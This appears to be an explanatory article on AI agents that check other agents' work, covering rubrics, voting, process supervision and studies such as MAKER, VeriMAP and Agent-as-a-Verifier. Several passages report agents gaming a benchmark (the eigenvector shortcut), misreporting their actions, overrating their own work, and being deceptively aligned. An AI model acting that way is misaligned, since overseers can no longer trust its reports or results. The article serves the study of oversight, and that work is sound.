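# AI agents that check other AI agents' work

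## What does it mean for one AI agent to check another's work?

Many AI systems divide a task among several agents and have some of them check the others' work before the system accepts it. People use such systems to write software, compile research briefs and draft technical documents. The checks range from comments that a programmer may ignore to refusals that stop an agent mid-task.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory of earlier calls. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, and reading the results. Its context is the text available to the model when it produces its next output, such as the instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of files. The harness is everything that engineers build around the model to make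 it an agent, including instructions, tools, memory and checks. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) also records a narrower sense, in which the harness is only the loop that calls the model and runs its tools.

De Macedo argues in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) that a harness needs a loop, tools, some context management and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A single model can have all four, so a harness does not need a second agent. Systems with several agents have up to three additional roles. The worker produces the work. The checker judges it and can accept it, reject it or send it back with findings. The orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

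### From request to delivery

Suppose a finance office wants an expense report compiled from 200 photographed receipts from ten employees who attended a trade fair. The orchestrator splits the receipts into ten batches of twenty, one per employee, and writes down the criteria for a finished report: it has one row per receipt, every amount matches its receipt, the total equals the sum of the rows, and no expense is claimed twice.

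A worker takes the fourth batch, reads the images and fills in a table. The checker then receives the table, the images and the conditions, but not the worker's notes. First a short program counts the rows and adds up the amounts, and finds no error in either. Then a language model opens each image and compares it with its row. Row 7 claims €1,180 for a hotel room, but the receipt shows €118. The program could not detect this because the worker's total contained the same error. Row 16 gives an amount for a receipt that is too faded to show one. The checker rejects the batch and sends back two findings, each with the row and the evidence.

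The worker corrects row 7 but returns the same guess for row 16. A second rejection uses up the allowed retries, so row 16 goes to a person in the finance office, who phones the employee. The other nineteen rows pass. The orchestrator joins all ten batches once they are in, and a last check on the whole report finds a taxi ride that two colleagues shared and both claimed, in separate batches that were each correct on their own.

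Real loops look much like this. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to the agent platform of the AI company Anthropic, includes the record of one. A writer agent drafted a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. A grader, running the same model in a fresh context, then checked the brief against a rubric of seven topics and opened every cited web page. The first draft covered five topics adequately. It gave no figure for the fees that utilities charge for peak demand, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news article, although the rubric required the company's own filing with the US securities regulator. The writer then used a document from the regulator's website, but the grader rejected that too, because it was a press release attached to a filing and the rubric asked for an annual or quarterly report. The third version passed about thirteen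 minutes after the start.

Both rejections depended on the rubric. The user's task asked only for "named-operator economics", which a news article would have satisfied. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader with a vague rubric tends to approve everything. If it is told to confirm that a brief "covers" a topic, it can approve the brief as soon as it finds a paragraph on that topic. Some designers therefore set the criteria before the work begins. In a system that Anthropic described in March 2026, the worker proposed what it would build next and how to verify it, and the checker reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. For one stage of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria.

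Loops also need a limit. On Anthropic's platform, the grader runs at most three times by default, and users can set a different limit of up to twenty, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*. If the work still falls short of the rubric at the limit, the session stops and someone has to decide what to do with the work.

### Four choices in every design

**What to check.** A checker can look at a single step, a finished part or the assembled whole. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) borrows a scheme from software engineering that covers all three levels. The first check compares each step's result with what that step was meant to return, the second tests whether the intermediate results fit together, and the third compares the final answer with the original request. A rejection then shows where the fault lies, so the system can redo one step without starting over. In the receipts example, a check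 on each batch catches the hotel bill while it is still one row in one table, but only a check on the whole can catch the shared taxi.

The cheapest checker to run is a fixed program, such as a test suite or the script that added up the receipts. It gives the same result every time and needs no calls to a model. But it misses any error its rule doesn't cover, as the script did with the hotel bill. Afoud and Wu call such a program a gate and run it first, then use a model, the judge, only for questions that no gate can answer. In their pilot, the gates produced eight of the nine corrections. The pilot had only 47 runs with one small model, so the ratio may not hold for other work. Still, running the gates first is sensible, and Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also advises developers to use a fixed tool wherever one exists.

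Where judgement is necessary, the checker can be the same model in a fresh context, as in the charger brief, or a different model. Miranda (2026), in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, describes sending every code change to three agents, each built by a different company. Each reviews the change independently, the agent that wrote it makes corrections until all three pass it, and people make the final decision. People are still the most common checkers. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents relied on human review to evaluate their agents' output, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used rule-based methods. The groups overlap heavily. Some teams interviewed for the paper had a model score its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring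 ones.

**What the checker sees.** A checker that gets only the finished expense table can test the arithmetic. With the images it can find the misread hotel bill, and with a log of the worker's actions it could notice that the worker never opened one of the files. The benchmark *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on delegated tasks such as answering email, splits these views among four verifiers:

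- a program that tests the final state of the database, for example whether the agent sent exactly one reply in a given thread;
- a model that compares the agent's changes to the database with those of a reference solution;
- a model that reads the agent's closing message to the user;
- a model that checks compliance with instructions and is the only one able to read the full record of the run.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes every verifier that applies to it. An agent can leave the database correct but misreport to the user what it did, or it can reach the right result in a way the user had forbidden. No single view of the attempt would reveal both problems.

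More information does not always help a checker. Designers often withhold the worker's reasoning so that the checker does not inherit its assumptions. The grader of the charger brief could not see how the writer had reached its draft, and Afoud and Wu's judges never read a transcript. The form of the evidence may matter as much as the amount. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a check catches more when it looks at the work in a different form. Running the code, or looking at a screenshot of the page it draws, works better than rereading it. Meiklejohn ranks an agent that inspects a screenshot of its own work equal to a separate checker that only rereads the code. This ranking is a practitioner's judgement that nobody has measured directly, but it fits the receipts example, where the decisive step was to go back to the images.

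The weakest verdict a checking agent can give is advice. The agents in Anthropic's *Code Review* look for bugs in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a body of code. The system then tests each suspected bug against the code's actual behaviour before posting it as a comment. The comments neither approve nor block the change. Anthropic runs this tool on nearly all of its own pull requests and leaves approval to people, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A stronger verdict sends the work back, as the grader did with the charger brief. The strongest is a veto. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries to do something outside its restricted environment, a separate reviewer agent can refuse. The refusal comes with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Three refusals in a row end Codex's turn.

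A checker's power often depends on how it is configured. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers a reviewer called Copilot that by default only provides an assessment of whether a change is ready. Since September 2026, administrators can let that assessment count as one of the approvals a change needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Copilot reviews the change in the same way under either setting.

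Afoud and Wu reserve the word "verification" for binding verdicts, which would exclude review comments, because a worker can ignore advice. But a worker is sometimes right to ignore advice, so giving a verdict more force makes sense only to the extent that the checker is reliable. In one condition tested in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewed its own answers and wrongly rejected 18 correct ones. When revising, it kept the correct answer in 15 of those cases and changed to a wrong one in the other three. If it had obeyed every mistaken rejection, its accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

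### Assigning, voting and self-checking

A system can have many agents without any of them checking another's work. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* treats assigning and checking as separate patterns. In the first, an orchestrator breaks down a task, hands out the pieces and merges the results. In the second, one model produces a response and, in a loop, another evaluates it and returns feedback. An orchestrator that merged ten batches of receipts without testing any of them would have assigned the work but not checked it. The same agent can do both jobs.

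Voting is easier to mistake for checking, but it measures agreement between answers without examining the work. The system runs the same task several times and returns the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) compares the two approaches. A model solves each problem four times. The voting method counts how often each answer appears, while in the verification methods a verifier reads the problem and one worked solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the counts. The difference matters most when the model is usually wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer to a problem is false, more samples only strengthen the false majority. In its experiments, this happened to small models on most of the hard science problems tested. If five workers all read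 a smudged 7 as a 1, they will agree on the wrong amount, but a checker that compares the amount with the credit card statement can still find the error.

In self-checking, a worker reviews its own output in the same context in which it produced it. This takes little effort and is the obvious thing to try, but the worker still holds every assumption that shaped the draft. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate checker was at first lenient in some of the same ways. In early runs it identified real problems, then persuaded itself to dismiss them and approved the work. The developer could correct this by rewriting the checker's instructions over several rounds, which proved far easier than making a worker critical of itself.

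By this definition, the same model in a fresh context counts as a checker, because it has not seen the conversation that produced the work. It is less certain how much the fresh context helps, and on its own it may help only a little. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and reported that a model was better at finding them in a new session than in the one that had produced the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the results, excluding one run of doubtful origin, and compared the two sessions on a score that combines how many errors were caught with how many findings were correct. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original one 27.1%, a gap that chance could easily explain. There is better evidence that more elaborate checkers help. For instance, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that one raised a working agent's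 success rate on three benchmarks.

### Mistakes and misconduct

A check may look for mistakes, such as a wrong total or a broken function, or for misconduct, such as an agent that sends passwords to a stranger's server or deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Most deployed checks look for mistakes. Code Review, for instance, focuses by default on bugs that would break a program in use. The reviewer in Codex instead checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the code is good. Checks for misconduct are spreading quickly, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that screens the actions of a widely used coding agent unless the user turns the check off. The two kinds can overlap, because a command that wipes a database does the same damage whether the agent ran it by mistake or on purpose.

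## Why divide a task into parts that can be checked?

Designers usually divide work like the receipts example, where the orchestrator could have given all 200 images to one worker and checked the finished report once. They do this for four reasons. Small errors compound over a long chain of steps unless something stops them. When a part fails, the system can redo that part and keep the rest. People can follow short, explicit steps more easily than one large step. And checking a part often takes less effort than producing it. The first reason is the strongest because it is mostly arithmetic, while the other three depend heavily on the task.

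### Errors compound over long chains

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability 0.99^n, which is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. A worker that misreads one receipt in a hundred would produce an error-free 200-row expense report only 13% of the time.

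Better models can complete longer tasks, but their errors still accumulate. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the success rate for the whole task falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, rather than after 100 steps at 99%. Checking each step can reduce errors as much as using a better model. For example, a worker might get 1% of steps wrong, with a checker that catches nine out of ten of those errors and never rejects correct work. If the worker's second try is always right, the error rate per step drops to 0.1%, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time.

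One error often does not ruin the whole task. A brief with one weak sentence is still useful, and an agent that runs its own code may notice at step 40 that it made a mistake at step 12. The arithmetic is based on the assumption that one error ruins everything, so it applies most directly to ledgers, data migrations and other work in which later steps use earlier results without checking them.

### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

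*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes the division of a task to its extreme. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier experiments from 2025, the leading models of the time solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

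MAKER has each agent choose a single move in the puzzle. The agent receives the rules, a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next agent. No agent reads the full history of moves, so a long record cannot confuse it.

For every move, the system samples answers from the model until one answer leads every other by k votes. This voting measures only agreement. Before counting votes, the system discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). Long answers were a good sign of confusion. About 10% of those over 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of the shorter ones.

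The chance that the vote picks the right move can be calculated from p, the probability that a single sample is correct, if we assume the worst case, in which all wrong samples agree on the same wrong move. The correct move's lead starts at zero, rises by one with each correct vote and falls by one with each wrong vote. Voting ends when the lead reaches k or −k.

Take any sequence of votes that the correct move wins with w votes against it. It has w + k votes in favour, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Now flip every vote. The result is a sequence that the correct move loses, with probability (1−p)^(w+k) × p^w. The winning sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as probable as the losing one, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so the total probabilities of winning and losing stand in the same ratio. They also add up to one, which gives:

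P(correct step) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps with independent errors, the probability that every step is right is this number raised to the power s. With p = 0.99 and a million steps, the results are:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
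| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step also needs few samples, about k/(2p−1) on average, or 4.1 at k = 4, so the whole task needs about 4.1 million calls.

The scheme works only because the parts are small. If each agent made 1,000 moves at a time, a vote would count towards the right answer only if all 1,000 moves were correct. At 99% accuracy per move, that happens once in 23,000 samples. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent. The right answer must also be more likely than any single wrong answer. At p = 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote with k = 4 is right only 16% of the time.

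They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Every move was correct. A lead of three was enough because the model's error rate was far below 1%. By the formula, k = 3 gives a 95% chance of a perfect run if the error rate is below about 0.36%. Each move took at least three calls, so the run took over 3.1 million calls. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, would have cost more even if it never made a mistake. The team estimated that using the small model saved thousands of dollars.

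Errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, though this happened on fewer moves when malformed answers were discarded.

A more serious objection is that the researchers divided the task themselves. They told every agent the strategy and defined in advance what counted as a step. The puzzle also has a well-known algorithm, so an agent that can write code could solve it in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues accept both points. They distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out) and say they tested only execution. In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed ways to split a problem and voted on the proposals. This worked well for multiplying large numbers, but people worked out how to divide that task long ago too. The experiment is strong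 evidence that a system can carry out a known plan with almost any reliability its owner will pay for, but it provides little evidence about work in which finding the steps is the hard part.

### Redoing only the part that failed

Checking each part also saves work. For example, a system might have a 100-step task, 99% reliability at each step, and a checker that never errs. If the checker looks only at the final result and can't locate the error, the system starts over after every failure and needs 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If it checks every step, the system repeats only the faulty ones and needs an average of 101 steps. The gap grows quickly with the length of the task. A 500-step task takes about 76,000 steps on average when only the final result is checked, and 505 when every step is.

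Checks also take work. If each check takes as much work as a step, checking all 100 steps raises the total from 101 to 202, which removes most of the advantage over 273. On short or reliable chains, a single check at the end may take less work overall. The advantage of checking every step also shrinks if the final check can identify the faulty step, as it did with the shared taxi in the receipts example.

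To find the faulty part, the system needs to know what each part should have delivered. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) had the planner, the agent that divides the task, specify this. For each part, the planner writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and writes the tests that the output must pass. A test can be a short Python program or a question in plain language for a model to judge. The worker sees its own part and the earlier results it needs, but not the whole task. If any test fails, the worker receives the reason and retries only that part, up to three attempts by default. If the part still fails, the planner reads the record of the run and writes a new plan, and all the work starts again, including the parts that had already passed.

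The researchers compared this system, VeriMAP, with single agents and with two other divided systems. One had no checks. The other had a generic checker, which received a part's instruction and judged the output against it. In all three divided systems, a larger model, GPT-4.1, did the planning and a smaller one, GPT-4o mini, did the work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| System | Questions across articles | Short programs | Hard programs | School maths | Olympiad maths |
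|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 61 | 81 | 27 | 90 | 25 |
| Large model alone | 68 | 90 | 36 | 92 | 41 |
| Divided, no checks | 67 | 79 | 28 | 57 | 21 |
| Divided, generic checker | 78 | 89 | 28 | 87 | 29 |
| Divided, planner's tests (VeriMAP) | 78 | 94 | 41 | 94 | 41 |

Dividing problems into parts without checks made the results worse. On school maths, the small model solved 90% of the problems alone, but only 57% when a stronger model divided them up for it. The generic checker recovered most of that loss, and the planner's tests recovered all of it.

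The tests helped most where the planner could write them as programs. Nearly all the tests for the hard programming tasks were in Python, and VeriMAP beat the generic checker there by 12 points. Its lead was under one point on the questions across articles, where nearly all the tests were in plain language. Precise tests also led to better second plans. Replanning raised VeriMAP's score on the hard programming tasks by nine points but did not raise the generic checker's.

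VeriMAP's results are less impressive when compared with the large model working alone. It led by ten points on the article questions and by less than one on olympiad maths. Results with other planners were mixed. OpenAI's o3 solved 59% of the olympiad problems alone, and VeriMAP solved 68% with o3 as its planner. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84% of the article questions alone, while VeriMAP answered only 65% with Sonnet 4 as its planner. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already very good at a task, writing a good plan for others can be harder than doing the task.

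In Afoud and Wu's pilot of VReAct, a system that divided the task did badly even though it had checks. The task was to answer questions that require four linked facts, using 20 paragraphs of text. An agent without checks answered none correctly in ten runs. With checks on each step and on the final answer, it answered eight correctly and declined the other two. Adding a planner that split each question into subtasks reduced the number of correct answers from eight to one.

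Their design includes a check on whether the parts fit together, but they had not built it for the pilot. Without it, an error went undetected on one question, which was to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where a certain Ignacio Esparza was born. (The answer is Sebastian Cabot.) The first subtask correctly returned Guadalajara, in Mexico. The second was to find a navigator linked to that region, and it returned the wrong man, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third was to name the explorer of the east coast of "the region" in the second result. That result was a person, not a region, but the third subtask still returned James Cook. Every check passed because each answer was of the type its subtask required and appeared in a source paragraph. A few lines of code comparing the types of adjacent results would have stopped the chain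 at the third subtask.

The step limit contributed to the failure, along with the missing check. The agent had 12 steps per question, so each of the four subtasks got three, enough to search, read and answer but not to search again. The pilot was also small, with only five questions, each run twice. The versions with checks also had rules against repeating the same action, and those rules alone might explain the rise from zero to eight. They cannot explain the fall to one, because the version with a planner had them too.

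### Small steps that people can follow

The idea that dividing a task helps people supervise AI predates today's agents. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed an early form of it in 2015 and 2016 and developed it with colleagues into a method called iterated amplification. The method starts with a person, or a model that imitates what a person would do in a short time. This agent gets a hard question and can pass subquestions to copies of itself, so the group can answer more than one member could alone. Developers then train a new model to give the group's answers directly, and repeat the process with that model. The hope is that if people can trust the small contributions, they can also trust the larger system built from them.

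Whether this can work depends on how much thinking can be divided into small parts. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, which describes the nonprofit's main research project, explores this with a thought experiment. In it, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The question is what you still couldn't work out. Factored cognition is the term for such arrangements, in which many small, mostly independent tasks add up to sophisticated reasoning.

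Ought later applied the idea to building AI systems, advising developers to supervise the process rather than the outcome. *The spectrum* (Ought, 2022) explains that developers who supervise outcomes adjust a system until its results score well, while those who supervise the process check whether each component does the right thing for its role. Engineers working on the James Webb Space Telescope, for example, could not launch a hundred telescopes and keep the design that worked, so they had to rely on a deployment plan made of well-understood parts. Similarly, a careful literature reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, tests each one for relevance and bias, and combines those that pass.

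Ought thought the approach suited questions whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years. It also thought the approach left less room for gaming, because a system that developers reward only for good-looking results may learn to make poor results look good. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* provided some evidence for this kind of supervision in mathematics. It reported that a model trained on feedback about each step of a solution judged solutions much more reliably than one trained on feedback about final answers. OpenAI did not know how far the result would apply to other fields. Work on the idea has continued, and since January 2025 it has also been called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", according to an update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.

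Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) applied the argument to agents. An agent of that time, such as AutoGPT, pursued a goal through steps written in ordinary language, so a person could judge each one, and its parts exchanged messages that people could read. Such an agent also got more out of a given model, so society could reach any level of AI capability with weaker models. Christiano considered weaker models less likely to be deceptively aligned (to behave well in training while pursuing other aims). On this view, an agent built from readable steps is safer than an equally capable model that does everything internally.

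The argument holds only as long as the steps stay readable and determine what the agent does. Ought warned that this might not last, because a developer can nearly always improve a score by training all the components together on the final result. After such training, the parts may no longer do what their labels suggest. Vision and language systems had already moved from structured designs to models trained end to end. A commenter on Christiano's post expected the same of agents, with developers relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on whole tasks and less on dividing tasks transparently. Developers now train many agents on whether the whole task succeeded. In a system built from such agents, a checker can still inspect the instructions and results that pass between them, but may not be able to inspect the work inside each agent.

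Dividing a task into small steps lets a person inspect any one of them, which helps in tracing a fault or testing a sample. A person could judge each of MAKER's three million answers in seconds, but nobody could read them all, so reading everything is a job for checkers other than people. Meyerson and colleagues also point to a safety benefit, which is that an agent that sees one small step and can act only on that step has little opportunity to do harm, even if nobody reads its work.

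### Checking is often easier than producing

An answer can be easier to check than to find. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers above one whose product is 8,633, but only one multiplication to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) uses a similar example, a solved Sudoku, to explain Ought's change of direction. Ought had been asking people to break questions down and answer the pieces, but found that any interesting question needed an enormous tree of subquestions. In 2019 it began to let experts, human or machine, produce an answer however they liked, and to divide the evaluation of that answer instead.

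The experiments tested whether a judge with little information could supervise people who had more. The judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a false but plausible one, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer and could pass on further questions in the same way.

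The trees also grew too large here. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for over two months without reaching a verdict. Even skilled participants occasionally made mistakes, and a single mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore planned to give each subtask to several people and let them vote, much as MAKER later did with models. By the end of that year, Ought had not shown that the method reliably identified honest answers.

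*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a simpler experiment that produced clearer results. Experts wrote true and false claims about film reviews and supported them with subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge saw only one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

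The judges did no better than chance when they saw no argument. With two-layer arguments and the most favourable settings, which the researchers picked after seeing the data, the system accepted only one of 25 false claims, but also only 10 of 24 true ones. Under other settings they reported, overall accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%, and judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely. So people who saw only one step could catch some bad arguments, but they also rejected many good ones.

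With one looser setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight cases the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one argument, four subclaims about a film's politics and its ban in China seemed to show that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread, when the reviewer was actually glad that its artistic treatment of history had spread. Each subclaim looked relevant, and it was easy to miss that none of them supported the claim's central point.

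Checking work is usually easier than producing it, but this advantage can shrink or disappear when the checker has to look for omissions. A checker can confirm that a quotation is genuine or that a sum is right by looking at what is there. To confirm that a literature review has missed no important study, the checker has to search again, which may take as long as the original search. The difference in effort is largest when the work can be verified directly, as with a solved puzzle or a program with good tests.

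### What makes a task hard to divide

Some tasks are hard to divide because nobody can do a part well without understanding the whole. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a test of this that Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans ran with Ought in late 2018. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The 103 participants spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

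Many players spent most of their turn catching up. One recalled opening ten-page documents that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug was still in the code at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

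Goldhaber and Evans did not measure how the same people would have done alone, and concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. Ten minutes is also a human limit. A language model reads ten pages in seconds, although it too can lose information when work passes from one agent to another. The difference between the bug and the prime test does apply to AI systems. A part is easy to hand over if its instructions fit on a page and its result has a clear test.

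Dividing a task also fails when no single part contains enough evidence. In Ought's film experiment, one false claim held that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could show this. Some true claims were also hard to prove with short quotations. A review may spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film sound innovative without ever using the word, so no single sentence proves the claim. Tone, originality and the coherence of a long argument also depend on the whole text, so someone has to judge it in one piece even if a system divides the writing.

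Tasks are hardest to divide when later steps depend on what earlier steps find. An orchestrator can list every batch of receipts before work begins, but it can't list the steps of a hunt for an unknown bug or of an open research question. In one version of the VReAct pilot, a model reviewed each plan before work started and rejected all five. The usual objection was that the plan did not guarantee that one thing would turn out to be the same as another, which no plan for a search can guarantee. A planner that revises the division as results come in, as VeriMAP's does after a failure, handles such tasks better, but each new plan needs new tests. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

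## How does a checker reach a verdict, and how much does it help?

A checker can run tests on the work, score it against a written rubric, or list the worker's claims and test each one. In experiments with coding agents, adding a separate checker usually raised the success rate by several percentage points, sometimes at almost no extra cost. But the same check can help one model and hurt another, and even an accurate checker can do harm if it interrupts a worker mid-task.

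### Tests, rubrics and claims

A test can pass work that contains errors the test doesn't check for. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to stop lines in a document from running into the margin by replacing words only with synonyms from a given list. The agent compiled the document, saw no warnings and finished. It failed the task because some of its replacements broke the rules for the list, which compiling could not reveal.

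A model with a rubric, like the grader of the charger brief, can judge qualities that are hard to test. Some of these checkers give the whole work a single score. Such scores are easy to compare, but they can be too close together to separate good work from bad. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, a model used an earlier method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, to score 180 agent runs between 0 and 1, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. A single score also doesn't show the worker what to fix.

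The third method is to test the worker's claims about its work one by one. In the receipts example, every row is a claim about an image, and the worker's closing message might add that it opened all twenty files. Testing these claims shows the checker where the worker assumed something without looking. But a worker makes no claims about things it forgot, so the checker also needs its own list of requirements.

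Zhang and colleagues built checkers that combine these methods. They instructed the checkers to list the task's requirements, with weights from 3 for the core ones to 1 for optional extras, and to run the work to test each item. In one variant, the checker must also treat every claim such as "tested" or "done" as a hypothesis and try to disprove it. Reading the code and seeing nothing wrong does not count as evidence.

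### Agent-as-a-Verifier

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a checker that divides these jobs among six model roles, with an ordinary program in charge. It works in three stages.

First, one role reads the task, the record of the run and the final answer, and writes down the worker's claims and how they depend on each other. The last claim is always that the delivered work does what the task requires. A second role turns each claim into conditions to check. For the last claim, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting files, so the worker cannot narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass". A third role then looks for cases that show the conditions are wrong. A condition is missing if all the conditions can hold while the claim is false, and a condition is too strict if it can fail while the claim is true.

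In the second stage, one role proposes a way to check each condition, another carries it out, and a third decides whether the evidence is good enough. A check may involve inspecting a file, running a program or using a proof tool. If a condition is about the delivered files, the evidence has to come from the files themselves, because the worker's log could be wrong.

Finally, the program combines the evidence into one of five verdicts: verified, supported by weaker evidence, partly checked, unverified or refuted. No model can award a pass. A crash or a malformed reply never counts in the work's favour, and a refutation requires conclusive evidence. The system saves all of this as a certificate, so a person can see what it checked and repeat the checks.

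The researchers tested the system on recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as recovering a damaged database. For each of 89 tasks, the checker had to pick a successful run out of five. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the others all five runs had passed the benchmark's tests or all five had failed. The system picked a successful run for 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for LLM-as-a-Verifier using the same model. Over all 89 tasks, the system reached 80 and LLM-as-a-Verifier reached 74, while a perfect checker would have reached 86. LLM-as-a-Verifier had previously reached about 78 with a different model.

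The counting method may have made the new system look better than it is. When several runs tied for first place, the task counted as a success if any of them had passed. Five broad verdicts probably produce more ties than fine-grained scores do.

The same system can also check an agent while it works. With the checker, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63 on its own. It solved 16 tasks that it had failed alone, but failed six that it had solved alone. It also solved 11 of 12 research-level mathematics problems, up from 8, and 45 of 50 tasks that involved triggering known software flaws, up from 37. The agent tried each task only once with the checker and once without, so luck may explain some of the differences. It also took about ten times as long with the checker, and the researchers did not test how much the agent alone would have gained from the same amount of computation.

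In one case, the checker found an error that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast function that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector, a direction in which the matrix only stretches or flips a vector. For a two-by-two matrix with top row a, b and eigenvalue λ, the worker used the shortcut (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic. The checker tried 4,083 matrices and found one where the shortcut failed, with a at about −5.4 × 10²³. At that size, λ and a were so close that the computer stored them as the same number, so λ − a came out as zero and the answer was wrong. The benchmark had checked only one random matrix of each size, so it gave the work full marks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent aimed for the score rather than the task. It could also have been carelessness, although the worker kept the shortcut after one of its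 own tests reported a failure with a two-by-two matrix.

The system made six wrong choices. In two cases, it approved failed work because its checks relied on files that the worker had produced. In two others, it read the task too literally and rejected the only successful run, once because the run had loaded a standard Python module that was not on the task's list of libraries. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check, for example because the check required an image model that its environment could not run. Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one fixed some other errors, but the stronger model still relied on the worker's files in one case and rejected the run with the extra module.

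### Deciding when to stop a run

A checker that scores a worker after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a good step 5% of the time and these mistakes are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of successful 20-step runs.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a way to limit this risk for a whole run. It needs a few hundred past runs, with the checker's scores and a label that says whether each final answer was correct. From some of these runs, a simple statistical model learns to estimate, after each step t, the ratio

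M_t = P(scores so far | the run fails) / P(scores so far | the run succeeds)

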